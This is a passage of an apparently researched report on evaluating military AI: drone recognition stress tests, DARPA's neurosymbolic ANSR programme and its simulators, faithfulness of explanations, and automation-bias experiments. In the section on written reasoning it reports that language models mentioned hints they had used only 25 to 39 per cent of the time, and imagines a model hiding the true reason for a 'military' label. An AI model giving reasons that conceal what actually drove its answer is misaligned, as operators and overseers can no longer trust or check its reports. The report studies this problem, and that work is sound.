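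An opponent's lack of knowledge about a system also protects it less as a war goes on. The opponent can recover a crashed drone and study its computer, or try several disguises and keep the one that draws the fewest attacks. RAND argues that the side that reacts faster gains the advantage. It estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and training personnel takes weeks, while the time needed to notice an attack depends partly on luck. Suppose an armed force takes three weeks to notice a new disguise, one to update the network and two to train crews. If the opponent changes the disguise every eight weeks, the network is vulnerable for six of them, not counting the time needed to test the update.

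An opponent who adapts can also change the overall error rate. Suppose the drone aid misses 10 per cent of uncovered trucks and 60 per cent of those under a particular net. If one truck in ten has the net, the aid misses 15 per cent overall. Once the opponent learns that the net works and puts it on every truck, the aid misses 60 per cent. Testers should therefore report the error rate for each condition, because an opponent can make the worst condition common.

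### Weaknesses nobody tested for

A good result in a stress test applies only to the few conditions and strengths that testers chose. Nine kinds of change, each absent or present at one of three strengths, can combine in 4⁹ = 262,144 ways. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested 28 of these for each network and set of pictures, never with more than one change at a time. A network that tolerates light dust and moderate dusk separately may still fail when they occur together. They also did not test snow or camouflage nets, and an opponent may invent a disguise that no tester has included.

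More tests reduce this uncertainty without removing it. Jordan and Sparrow leave open whether testers can characterise a learned system's worst-case performance well enough to support certification. A failed test is easier to use. For example, finding only two people out of 759 is reason enough to exclude night flights from those detectors' operating conditions.

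## Simulated missions and DARPA's tests of neurosymbolic systems

Stress tests on altered images measure how well a network recognises things, but a drone on a mission must also choose where to fly and when to report. A crew can fly only a few test missions a day, while a simulator can run thousands overnight without risk to anyone. DARPA has made simulated missions central to its research on neurosymbolic systems, which it hopes will be more reliable than neural networks alone.

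### The case for combining networks with rules

DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) invited proposals for a research programme of the same name. DARPA argued that neural networks can process raw sensor data but generalise poorly to new situations and are hard to interpret. Programs built from written rules are easier to analyse but perform poorly on noisy sensor data and in situations their programmers did not foresee. Adding more rules has not solved this. DARPA cites Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that is still inadequate for many real tasks.

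DARPA also saw limits in its earlier Assured Autonomy programme, which funded the taxiing monitors. The programme's tools helped engineers find faults in networks, but the only repair was retraining, which might not remove the fault. Monitors that frequently intervened could also still make missions fail.

ANSR's hypothesis is that many of these faults arise because networks lack background knowledge and treat each set of data as unrelated to the others. A person who watches a car enter a tunnel expects it to come out at the other end, but a network that processes each frame separately does not use earlier frames to predict this. DARPA expected that a hybrid with this kind of knowledge would generalise better and be easier to check. As early support, it cited two studies of tasks much narrower than a military mission. In one, a hybrid controller avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment.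 In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of objects' positions and orientations, with accuracy 30 to 40 per cent above the baseline in several cases.

Training a neural network together with symbolic rules is difficult. The learning algorithm adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the loss, but a strict rule's output usually stays the same until a label flips, which leaves the algorithm no basis for an adjustment. Many designs therefore replace strict rules with smooth approximations. *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American government laboratory PNNL, describes significant limits on the speed and performance of such designs and investigates a method that does not need the whole system to be smooth.

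### DARPA's requirements

DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it is robust to changes in its surroundings and to deliberate attack, supported by an assurance framework with several kinds of evidence about safety and risk, and predictable with respect to a specification and "models of 'fitness'". A drone that missed half its targets in all weathers could come close to meeting these conditions if it did so predictably, so the programme also needs measures of mission performance.

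DARPA divided the work into four technical areas: hybrid algorithms, assurance methods, a demonstration platform, and evaluation. The assurance teams were to identify an "assured region", the set of situations in which evidence shows that a system meets its specification, and to estimate the risk outside it. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the evaluator. Its role includes trying to disprove the other teams' claims as a red team, so its results may be more informative than the developers' own.

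In the guiding mission, a drone carries out surveillance of a dense, busy city. A soldier marks an area of interest, and the drone explores it without further help. It must avoid collisions, distinguish opponents from civilians and build a shared map of people, vehicles, threats and safe routes. DARPA also wants the drone to carry a payload of "effects", a military term that can include weapons, with a person supervising their use.

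The plan had three phases. In the first 18 months, teams would test separate skills in simulation, sometimes with perfect perception or a person guiding the flight. Over the next 15 months, they would combine these skills into complete missions. They would spend the last 15 months preparing for a live exercise at a military site.

DARPA's target was a tenfold improvement over existing baselines. It projected that existing systems would recognise objects with 60 per cent accuracy and activities with 30 to 40 per cent or less. Accuracy cannot rise tenfold from 60 per cent, so for object recognition the target makes sense only as a tenfold reduction in errors, from 40 to 4 per cent. DARPA also wanted performance to fall by less than 5 per cent when evaluators alter a scene, for instance by changing the types of vehicles and how they move. An accuracy of 96 per cent could fall only to about 91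 per cent under this requirement.

### The HAMERITT simulator

*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes HAMERITT, the simulator that Systems & Technology Research and Microsoft built for ANSR. A video-game engine draws the scenes and models the physics. For each mission, the simulator generates two files. One contains the briefing, with search areas, no-fly zones, the probability that a target is in each area, and clues such as a white garage to the right of the target car. The other sets the starting positions and routes of people and vehicles, the weather and the drone's sensors. Because the simulator places every vehicle, evaluators know the ground truth.

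The clues let evaluators test whether a system can use information that the target's appearance does not provide. For example, if two blue cars look identical, the system can tell them apart only by the garage. But such a task also favours a hybrid over a network that cannot receive the clue.

The simulator can add snow, rain, dust, fog, wind, leaves and camera noise, or change the time of day. It can also place no-fly zones where they block the best view of a target. For the first evaluation, it produced more than 9,000 variations of search missions, all in one suburban neighbourhood. Because they share that setting, the variations are not independent trials, and they are weak evidence of how a system would perform among tower blocks. Keno and colleagues planned to move to a denser city later.

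Teams at this stage could work on flying and perception separately. The flying software received a perfect report whenever a target came into view, and the perception software received pictures from routes that guaranteed a view. Separating them makes faults easier to locate but excludes interactions between the two. Suppose the flying software brings 70 per cent of targets into view and the perception software recognises 80 per cent of those on the guaranteed routes. The complete system would find 56 per cent of targets if its own routes gave equally good views, and fewer if they gave brief glimpses from awkward angles.

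### How NEUSIS searches for a car

*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed public test of an ANSR system. The Monash University team used HAMERITT to simulate a drone searching for parked cars. The drone has five minutes to find cars that match descriptions such as "red SUV" in a neighbourhood 500 metres square, which is not enough time to search every area.

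In the first stage of NEUSIS, perception, a large language model writes a short program that calls several neural networks in turn to find the cars in the camera picture, outline them and classify their colour and type. A conventional tracking program links sightings of the same car in successive frames. The software then uses a depth camera to calculate where each pixel inside a car's outline lies in space, and averages these points to estimate the car's position.

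These estimates go into a symbolic world model, a map of objects with probabilities attached. Rules discard physically impossible detections, such as a car inside a wall or high above the ground. The model then combines repeated sightings with a Bayesian filter, which gives more weight to the more precise ones. In the simplest case, with two position estimates x₁ and x₂ and typical errors s₁ and s₂, the combined estimate is

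x = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

If one sighting places a car 10 metres along a street with an error of 4 metres, and another places it at 14 metres with an error of 2, the combined estimate is 13.2 metres with an error of 1.8. The model updates the probabilities for colour and type in a similar way. It reports a car when the probability that the car matches a description exceeds a threshold.

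The planner uses the same map. A solver chooses the order in which to search the areas and how long to spend in each, based on the area's size, the travel time and the probability of finding a target there. A standard route-finding algorithm plots a path around obstacles and no-fly zones. Inside an area, the drone repeatedly flies to the nearest point it has not yet visited. After each area, the planner uses the updated probabilities to choose the next.

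Engineers can check this planner the way they check other conventional software. For instance, they could prove that no planned path crosses a no-fly zone on the map. But the drone could still enter the real zone if its satellite navigation gave the wrong position.

### Results of the search experiments

The baseline combined YOLO-World, a network that finds objects from a text description, with Fields2Cover, a planner that plots back-and-forth routes over an area. Cai and colleagues then replaced the parts one at a time. The table gives the share of targets that each version reported within 5 metres of their true position. It also gives the F1 score of the final reports on a scale from 0 to 100, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

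| Planner | Perception | World model | Targets found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | No | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| NEUSIS | YOLO-World | No | 31.7% | 6.2 |
| Fields2Cover | NEUSIS | No | 36.2% | 24.4 |
| Fields2Cover | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.3% | 30.6 |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.3% | 41.3 |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.8% | 52.1 |

The complete system found about twice as many targets as the baseline, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the share of targets found does not penalise false reports enough. A drone that reported every car it passed would score well. The baseline found 30 per cent of the targets but had an F1 score of only 4.4 because it produced many false reports. The complete system's final reports had a precision of 60 per cent and a recall of 48 per cent. Four in ten of these reports were therefore wrong, which would be dangerous if anyone used them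 to choose targets.

The world model raised the share of targets found by about 22 percentage points with the NEUSIS planner, but made almost no difference with Fields2Cover. Cai and colleagues attribute this to their planner's routes, which let the camera view cars from more directions and so give the system more evidence before it reports. Most of the gain came from simple physical rules. With only these rules in the world model, the system found 59.8 per cent of targets, and the Bayesian filter added 2 percentage points. But the version without a world model appears to have lacked the tracking program too, so some of the gain may have come from tracking.

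In another set of ablations, experiments that add or remove one part at a time, much of the improvement had little to do with logic. The F1 score of the final reports rose from 5.4 to 52.1 as the researchers added parts. A better calculation of positions from the depth camera contributed 19.9 points, newer networks 5.5, and specially trained classifiers for colour and type 10.5. The world model added 8.0 points and the tracker 2.8. The baseline in the main comparison placed each car using the centre of its box, which was the least accurate method in this experiment. Part of the baseline's poor score may therefore come from crude geometry that engineers could have corrected without a world model.

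The planner's contribution is clearer from a further experiment, in which the researchers replaced the perception networks with perfect reports of any target within 25 metres. A drone that visited the areas in random order found 20.8 per cent of targets. Choosing areas by their probability of containing a target raised this to 43.8 per cent, and better allocation of time and coverage of each area raised it to 54.5 per cent.

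Cai and colleagues do not give the number of missions, so the uncertainty in these figures is unknown. If the missions contained 60 independent targets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the complete system would be about 49 to 74 per cent; with 600, it would be about 58 to 66 per cent. The advantage over the baseline would be convincing in either case, but the 2-point gain from the Bayesian filter would not.

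The world model also starts with an exact map of the neighbourhood's walls, trees and roads. In a real city under attack, the rule against cars inside walls could lead the system to discard a correct detection of a car parked where a wall had collapsed. The researchers acknowledge that they tested NEUSIS only in simulation and that it relies on accurate maps and position data.

### How errors in perception reach the rules

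Suppose a rule uses four labels from a neural network to decide whether a vehicle is military. If each label is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right with probability

0.95⁴ = 0.81

A proof that the software applies the rule correctly does not change the probability that all four labels are right. With ten labels and independent errors, the probability that all are right falls to 60 per cent. If errors are not independent, the probability for four labels could be anywhere from 80 per cent, if errors never coincide, to 95 per cent, if they always do.

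A wrong label does not always lead to a wrong decision. If a rule classifies a vehicle as military when it has either a turret or a missile launcher, an error about one may not change the decision when the other is present. Rules can also remove errors that conflict with background knowledge, as in NEUSIS. Suppose 70 of 100 detections are correct, and a rule discards 20 of the 30 false ones and 2 of the correct ones. Precision rises from 70 to 87 per cent. But a rule against cars inside walls cannot help when the network labels an ambulance on a road as a military truck, because a military truck on a road is physically possible.

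*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) reports the same weakness in a system that chooses landing sites for drones. A network divides the camera image into labelled regions, and written rules use a map of these regions to decide where landing is safe. The system chose sites more robustly than small learned baselines in 72 simulated scenarios and 100 simulated trials that used real hardware. Its developers nevertheless identify perception as the main limitation, because the rules work from false information when the network mislabels a region. Even if all 100 hardware trials had been independent and successful, they would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent.

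Another ANSR design compares several models to catch such errors. Jha (2025), of the research institute SRI, describes a committee of neural and symbolic models that share a set of concepts and check whether their conclusions are consistent. As with a vote among redundant programs, the benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. If two models each mislabel 5 per cent of vehicles and give the same wrong label in half of those cases, the check misses errors on 2.5 per cent of vehicles, compared with at most 0.25 per cent if the errors were independent.

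### Measuring what the symbolic part adds

To find out whether rules make a system more reliable, testers would need to run the same missions with and without the rules, using the same networks, sensors and planner. They would also need to test a competing neural system that receives the same maps and clues as extra inputs and as much engineering effort. Otherwise, an improvement might come from the extra information rather than the rules. The NEUSIS ablations approximate the first comparison, but they do not include a competing neural system with the same map.

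Because both systems fly the same missions, testers can focus on those where the results differ. Suppose that in 200 independent missions both systems succeed in 90 and both fail in 60. The hybrid alone succeeds in 35 and its competitor alone in 15. If the systems were equally good, each of the 50 differing missions would be like a coin toss, and the chance of the hybrid winning at least 35 would be about one in 300. The missions should take place in neighbourhoods that were not used to write the rules or train the systems, because DARPA hopes hybrids will generalise better to new situations.

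Systems for cyber defence are similarly hard to compare. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025), a review since extended to papers from early 2026, examined 103 publications on tasks such as detecting intrusions and analysing malware. It found that systems that integrated neural networks and symbolic methods more closely often performed better, but that standards for evaluation were still at an early stage. Without common tests, a better score may reflect an easier dataset or a weaker baseline.

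Only 77 of the review's 103 papers describe neurosymbolic systems, and the other 26 provide context. Papers were selected partly for demonstrating that neurosymbolic methods are effective in security, which would tend to exclude failed attempts. In one of the review's most prominent results, VulnBot, a group of cooperating AI agents that probes computers for weaknesses, completed 30.3 per cent of its tasks, compared with 9.1 per cent for a baseline. Dividing work among agents is different from adding symbolic reasoning, so this result is little evidence of whether symbolic reasoning helps. The reviewers also scored some systems on how well they connect to security concepts, respond to analysts and serve defensive aims, but describe these scores as their own judgements on a small sample. A defence ministry could not use these findings to estimate reliably how many intrusions a neurosymbolic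 system would miss on its networks.

### Whether a simulator predicts real missions

A simulated mission is useful evidence about real ones only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause failures. The extra training on simulated darkness described earlier did not help on real night pictures. Simulated results are more likely to mislead when developers train and test in the same simulator, as ANSR teams could in HAMERITT, because a network can learn features of the graphics that real scenes lack.

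Engineers can check the parts of a simulator separately. They can photograph a real street, reproduce it in the simulator and compare a network's errors on the two sets of pictures. They can also send the same commands to a real and a simulated drone and compare their paths. These checks don't measure how errors in vision and flight combine, so testers also need to fly some complete missions both in reality and in the simulator.

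Suppose a drone fails in 10 per cent of 5,000 simulated missions. Testers then fly 50 missions in reality and reproduce each one in the simulator, with the same route, targets and weather. The real drone fails nine times and the simulated one five. They can correct the simulator's figure by the average difference:

estimated failure rate = 10% + (9 − 5)/50 = 18%

The precision of this estimate depends on whether the simulated and real drones fail on the same missions. If all five simulated failures match real ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 10 to 26 per cent. If only three match, it is 7 to 29 per cent, about as wide as the interval from the 50 real flights alone, so the 5,000 simulated missions add almost no precision. A simulator can therefore predict the average failure rate quite well but predict poorly which conditions are dangerous. The correction also applies only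 to the kinds of mission that testers actually flew.

Keno and colleagues had not yet compared simulated results with real flights. They planned to model the drone's flight more accurately and then hold live tests to measure how well the simulator's results transfer. Until such results appear, the NEUSIS figures apply only to cars in HAMERITT's simulated neighbourhood, and a real drone could fail considerably more often.

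### ANSR's later results and CLARA

DARPA's original schedule would put ANSR in its final phase in 2026, ending around January 2027. As of early November 2026, DARPA appears to have published no flight results and no evaluation by the Johns Hopkins laboratory. The programme's public page, DARPA's *ANSR*, describes aims but gives no results. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists budgets that rise from $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fall to $4 million in 2026. Its analyst attributes the fall to a budget reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing completion. DARPA may have unreleased results, so the lack of published ones is weak evidence of failure, but it leaves outsiders with only the developers' own tests.

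Vanderbilt University is one of the participating universities. Its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* describes the expected advantages in performance, safety and ease of verification, but states that these claims "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

DARPA has since begun CLARA, another programme on combining learning with reasoning. Grosof (2026), in the bidders' briefing *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, describes it as exploratory research into new foundations for high-assurance systems. *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that teams will develop methods whose reasoning people can follow and verify, and software libraries that let different methods work together. DARPA does not appear to call CLARA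 a successor to ANSR. CLARA's focus on basic research suggests that DARPA still regards assuring hybrid systems as an open problem.

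## Experiments on explanations and operators' reliance

DARPA hopes that hybrid systems will reason in ways people can follow. An explanation is useful to a drone crew only if it reflects what the system computed and helps the crew make better decisions. Researchers test these two properties separately because an explanation can have one without the other.

### Types of explanation

Suppose the drone aid labels a vehicle "military" with a score of 0.93, and the operator wants to know why. One answer is a heat map, the coloured overlay described earlier. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the score f would change if the brightness xᵢ of each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixel according to the size of

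|∂f/∂xᵢ|

A saliency map shows where in an image the network was sensitive, but not what it responded to there. If the map marks the front of a truck in red, the network may have responded to a gun, a shadow or mud.

Software can also show the operator training pictures that the network represents in nearly the same way as the new one, along with their true labels. If they all show armoured carriers in deep mud, the operator may suspect that the mud produced the network's label for the new picture.

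A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, such as "without the tube on the roof, the score would be 0.35". The operator can then zoom in to see whether the tube is a gun barrel or a drainpipe. Such explanations are hard to generate. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) point out that people think about objects while a vision network receives pixels, and that many different changes would usually alter a decision. In their example, flowers died because nobody watered them. The Queen of England could have watered them, but people regard only the gardener's failure as relevant. Researchers have not settled how software should choose which changes are relevant.

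A neurosymbolic version of the aid could print a symbolic trace, which lists the facts and rules that led to the label, such as "tracks detected, turret detected, no red cross detected, therefore military". If a language model that accepts images does the labelling, it can write its reasoning in ordinary sentences before giving the label.

People may like an explanation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment with 1,150 people on an online drawing and guessing platform. Those who saw similar examples felt they understood the system better and thought it was more capable. Counterfactual examples did not always improve opinions, because they exposed the system's limits. An armed force might want its operators to think less of a system with such limits.

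### Whether the explanation reflects the computation

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two now-standard tests of heat maps. In the first, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map still outlines a truck in the picture, it cannot show what the network learned, because the random network has learned nothing. In the second, they train another network of the same design on the same pictures with the labels shuffled, then compare its maps with those of the properly trained network.

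Several popular methods did badly. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the calculation above, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. In some cases, the maps of trained and random networks differed numerically but looked very similar to a person, so the difference would be of little help to an operator who sees only the picture.

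*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the first test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. The condition is not sufficient, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would produce new speckles for new weights and so pass the test.

Failing a sanity check is not always decisive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the pictures. Its experiments used composite pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew which object a good map should highlight. Both Guided Backprop and the plain calculation passed on these pictures. A programme office would therefore need to run the tests on its own network and aerial pictures.

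*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later adapted the tests to networks that both locate and name objects, as the drone aid does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the first test to a vision transformer designed to be interpretable. Randomising the transformer's weights changed the maps considerably.

Written reasoning needs a different test, because it can sound convincing even when it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, its own model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about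 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer apply. A model used in the drone aid might label a van "military" because somebody had marked the area as a suspected enemy position, but mention only the van's roof rack in its explanation.

A symbolic trace is faithful about the rules, because the software actually executed them. It gives no reason why the network detected a turret.

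### Appropriate reliance

Even a faithful explanation may not help operators. They rely on an aid appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Testers need to score the two separately, because an operator who accepts all advice scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

Let q be the share of labels that are correct, A the share of correct labels the operator accepts, and W the share of wrong labels the operator rejects. With only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer, so the accuracy of operator and aid together is

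qA + (1 − q)W

Suppose the aid labels 200 vehicles, 160 of them correctly. A crew works through these without explanations, then through an equally difficult set with heat maps.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted, out of 160 | 144 | 152 |
| Wrong labels rejected, out of 40 | 28 | 16 |
| Agreement with the aid | 78% | 88% |
| Accuracy of crew and aid together | 86% | 84% |

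The heat maps raised the crew's agreement with the aid by 10 percentage points but lowered their accuracy by 2. The crew accepted 8 more correct labels and 12 more wrong ones. If testers had measured only agreement, or only the crew's stated trust in the aid, they would have reported that the heat maps helped.

The same change in behaviour would have helped with a more accurate aid. Here A rose by 0.05 and W fell by 0.30, so the heat maps help only if 0.05q is greater than 0.30(1 − q), which requires the aid to be right more than about 86 per cent of the time. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time over summer farmland would meet this threshold. If snow reduced its accuracy to 70 per cent, the heat maps would lower the crew's accuracy by about 5 percentage points when they most needed to catch the aid's mistakes. The calculation gives both types of error equal weight, although they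 are seldom equally harmful.

Bansal and colleagues observed this pattern in an experiment with more than 1,500 participants, described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). Explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendations, including wrong ones. People and model together still did better than the model alone. The crew with heat maps above also did better than the aid alone, at 84 per cent compared with 80, but the crew would have done better still without the heat maps. Only a comparison of the same team with and without explanations can therefore show whether the explanations helped.

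### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA funded many such comparisons in its Explainable AI (XAI) programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha describe the plan in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Eleven teams built systems that could explain their outputs, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. The intended users were intelligence analysts, who must decide which of a program's findings to pursue, and operators, who must decide which tasks to give an autonomous vehicle.

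The plan had participants work under four conditions: an explainable system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and a conventional system that could not produce explanations. Comparing full explanations with none isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the explainable system without explanations to the conventional system shows whether making the model explainable reduced its accuracy. The partial explanations help to identify which features matter.

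Researchers were to measure user satisfaction, task performance and whether people trusted the system at the right times. They also tested each person's mental model, or understanding of how the system works, for example by asking what it would do next. A system could receive extra credit if users were able to correct its errors.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, and the rest worked through the experiments on their own, often online. Turek, the programme's manager, reports in the summary *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The effects of explanations also changed over time.

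DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems but let them study a variety of tasks instead, so the results from the 12,700 participants do not support a single estimate of how much explanations help. Most of the participants were not soldiers or analysts.

Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, which seems to contradict the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Both results are plausible, because a heat map centred on a muddy verge makes the AI's error obvious, while the earlier one that highlighted a drainpipe makes the error more convincing. The average effect will depend on how many errors of each kind a test contains.

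A good mental model of a system does not guarantee good decisions. In one explainable AI study, radiologists looked at similar examples chosen to explain how a program diagnosed collapsed lungs. They could predict the program's answer better than they could identify the condition itself. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the usual ways of scoring such predictions can mislead. For instance, a simple right-or-wrong score treats a near miss as a complete misunderstanding. The researchers used an alternative measure with 69 participants to find out which people an explanation served well.

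In one of the more encouraging XAI studies, by Druce and colleagues, participants who had each played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours defended a base and could hand part of the task to an AI agent. The agent was useful in some situations and harmful in others. After seeing counterfactual explanations, participants understood better when to use the agent, and their joint performance with it improved. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. An earlier version of the task had failed because it needed a sophisticated agent, whose behaviour nobody could explain to a non-expert in the hour available. A drone crew would have longer to train, but a military mission is more complicated than a small game.

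Explanations were arguably more useful to the engineers. Druce and colleagues tried to explain an agent that played the video game Amidar well, but could find no consistent sense in its choices. When they removed some enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. The agent had memorised actions for familiar situations, which was not apparent from its high score. Turek describes how a person with an XAI tool also did better than the automated detectors available in 2020 at examining networks suspected of having been trained on poisoned data.

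In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 core papers on experiments with people. The papers' results for trust, understanding and the joint performance of people and AI were often inconsistent, which Rong and colleagues attributed mainly to differences in method.

### Automation bias in security tasks

Most of these experiments were unrelated to war. An exception is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, did a simplified military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Each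 person completed five practice rounds and ten real ones, some of them without advice.

People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were more likely to follow the algorithm than those with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after the algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. People who know a little about AI may trust it more than their knowledge justifies.

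These percentages include people who switched to the right answer, so they measure willingness to change rather than automation bias. Participants also averaged only 53 per cent during practice, when guessing would give 50, so many had good reason to doubt their own judgement. The results for people who did poorly during practice are more informative. About half of the changes that affected accuracy corrected an error among those with the least AI background, which is no better than chance when half the advice is wrong. The share rose to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most AI background.

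In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check that advice.

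| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The adjusted figures are the better measure because they account for rounds in which the advice was right, when nobody could follow wrong advice. They also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Whether the figures are adjusted or unadjusted, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

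The cadets also responded to information about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when told that these were unfinished. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). An armed force would want operators to respond as the cadets did, provided that what it tells them about testing is accurate.

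Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one course, answered in 2025 whereas the public answered in 2022, and were much better at the task. The statistical adjustment reduces these problems but does not remove them.

The study is less informative about correct advice. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, close to the number expected if it covered every easier round with an algorithm (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524). Only about half of those rounds had correct advice, so if the figure does cover them all, cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count therefore probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change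 it. Testers can avoid this by recording the operator's judgement before the advice appears and counting only cases where the two differ.

The aids in both experiments also gave wrong advice about half the time, which would be unacceptable in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Crews using an aid that is rarely wrong might therefore miss a larger share of its errors than the cadets did. The experiments did not test what happens when an aid fails to raise an alarm. The aids also gave no explanations for their advice, so the experiments measured reliance but not whether explanations improve it.

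### Whether to require explanations

Official policies already call for systems that people can understand, and some officials want explanation built into requirements. *XAI* (2022), a page about the DARPA programme from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), says autonomous systems' inability to explain themselves limits their effectiveness. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) includes explainable models, activity logs and performance monitoring in a checklist for programme requirements.

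The best argument for such a requirement is that explanations may help where test results no longer apply. In a snow-covered town, for example, a crew could see that a heat map highlights a snowdrift and know not to trust the label. Explanations can also reveal faults in systems that score well, as they did with the Amidar agent. After a mistaken attack, investigators need to know the cause so that engineers can prevent another.

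People who prefer to judge systems by tested performance can answer that we accept many things we cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because it was effective, before anyone knew how it worked. Requiring explanations could lead programmes to choose a less accurate model, or to add heat maps that satisfy an inspector but mislead a crew. However, explanation need not reduce accuracy. Turek reports that a technique first developed for explanation raised a network's accuracy on similar types of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. The comparison with aspirin is also weaker in war, because an enemy, unlike a disease, can study a system's test results and change its behaviour within weeks.

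Explanations also take time. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analyse a hypothetical aid for air traffic controllers. A recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time brings no benefit. After several such cases, the controller may start ignoring the aid or accepting its recommendations without understanding them. An explanation that takes 20 seconds to read could cause the same problems for a crew with 10 seconds to decide.

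The evidence for requiring explanations is stronger for developers and investigators than for operators. Developers have hours to study an explanation and can test it by altering the picture and running the network again. Operators usually can't, and experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help them. Before giving a crew heat maps, a programme should show, in a trial with and without them, that the crew rejects more wrong labels with them and still accepts enough correct ones.

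Such a trial needs many wrong labels. If crews reject 70 per cent of wrong labels without heat maps and 80 per cent with them, testers would need about 290 independent wrong labels in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An aid that mislabels one vehicle in 20 would have to label 11,600 vehicles to produce all 580. Testers can plant wrong labels instead, but if they plant too many, the crew will be more suspicious than on a real mission.

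## Evaluations of general-purpose language models for military work

The drone aid does one job, and testers can compare each of its labels with the actual vehicle. Armed forces have also begun to use large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. An officer might use the same model to summarise an intelligence report and draft a supply plan. US Central Command used Claude to help select targets in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Good results on one of these tasks are only weak evidence that a model will do well on the others.

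### Why language models are harder to test than classifiers

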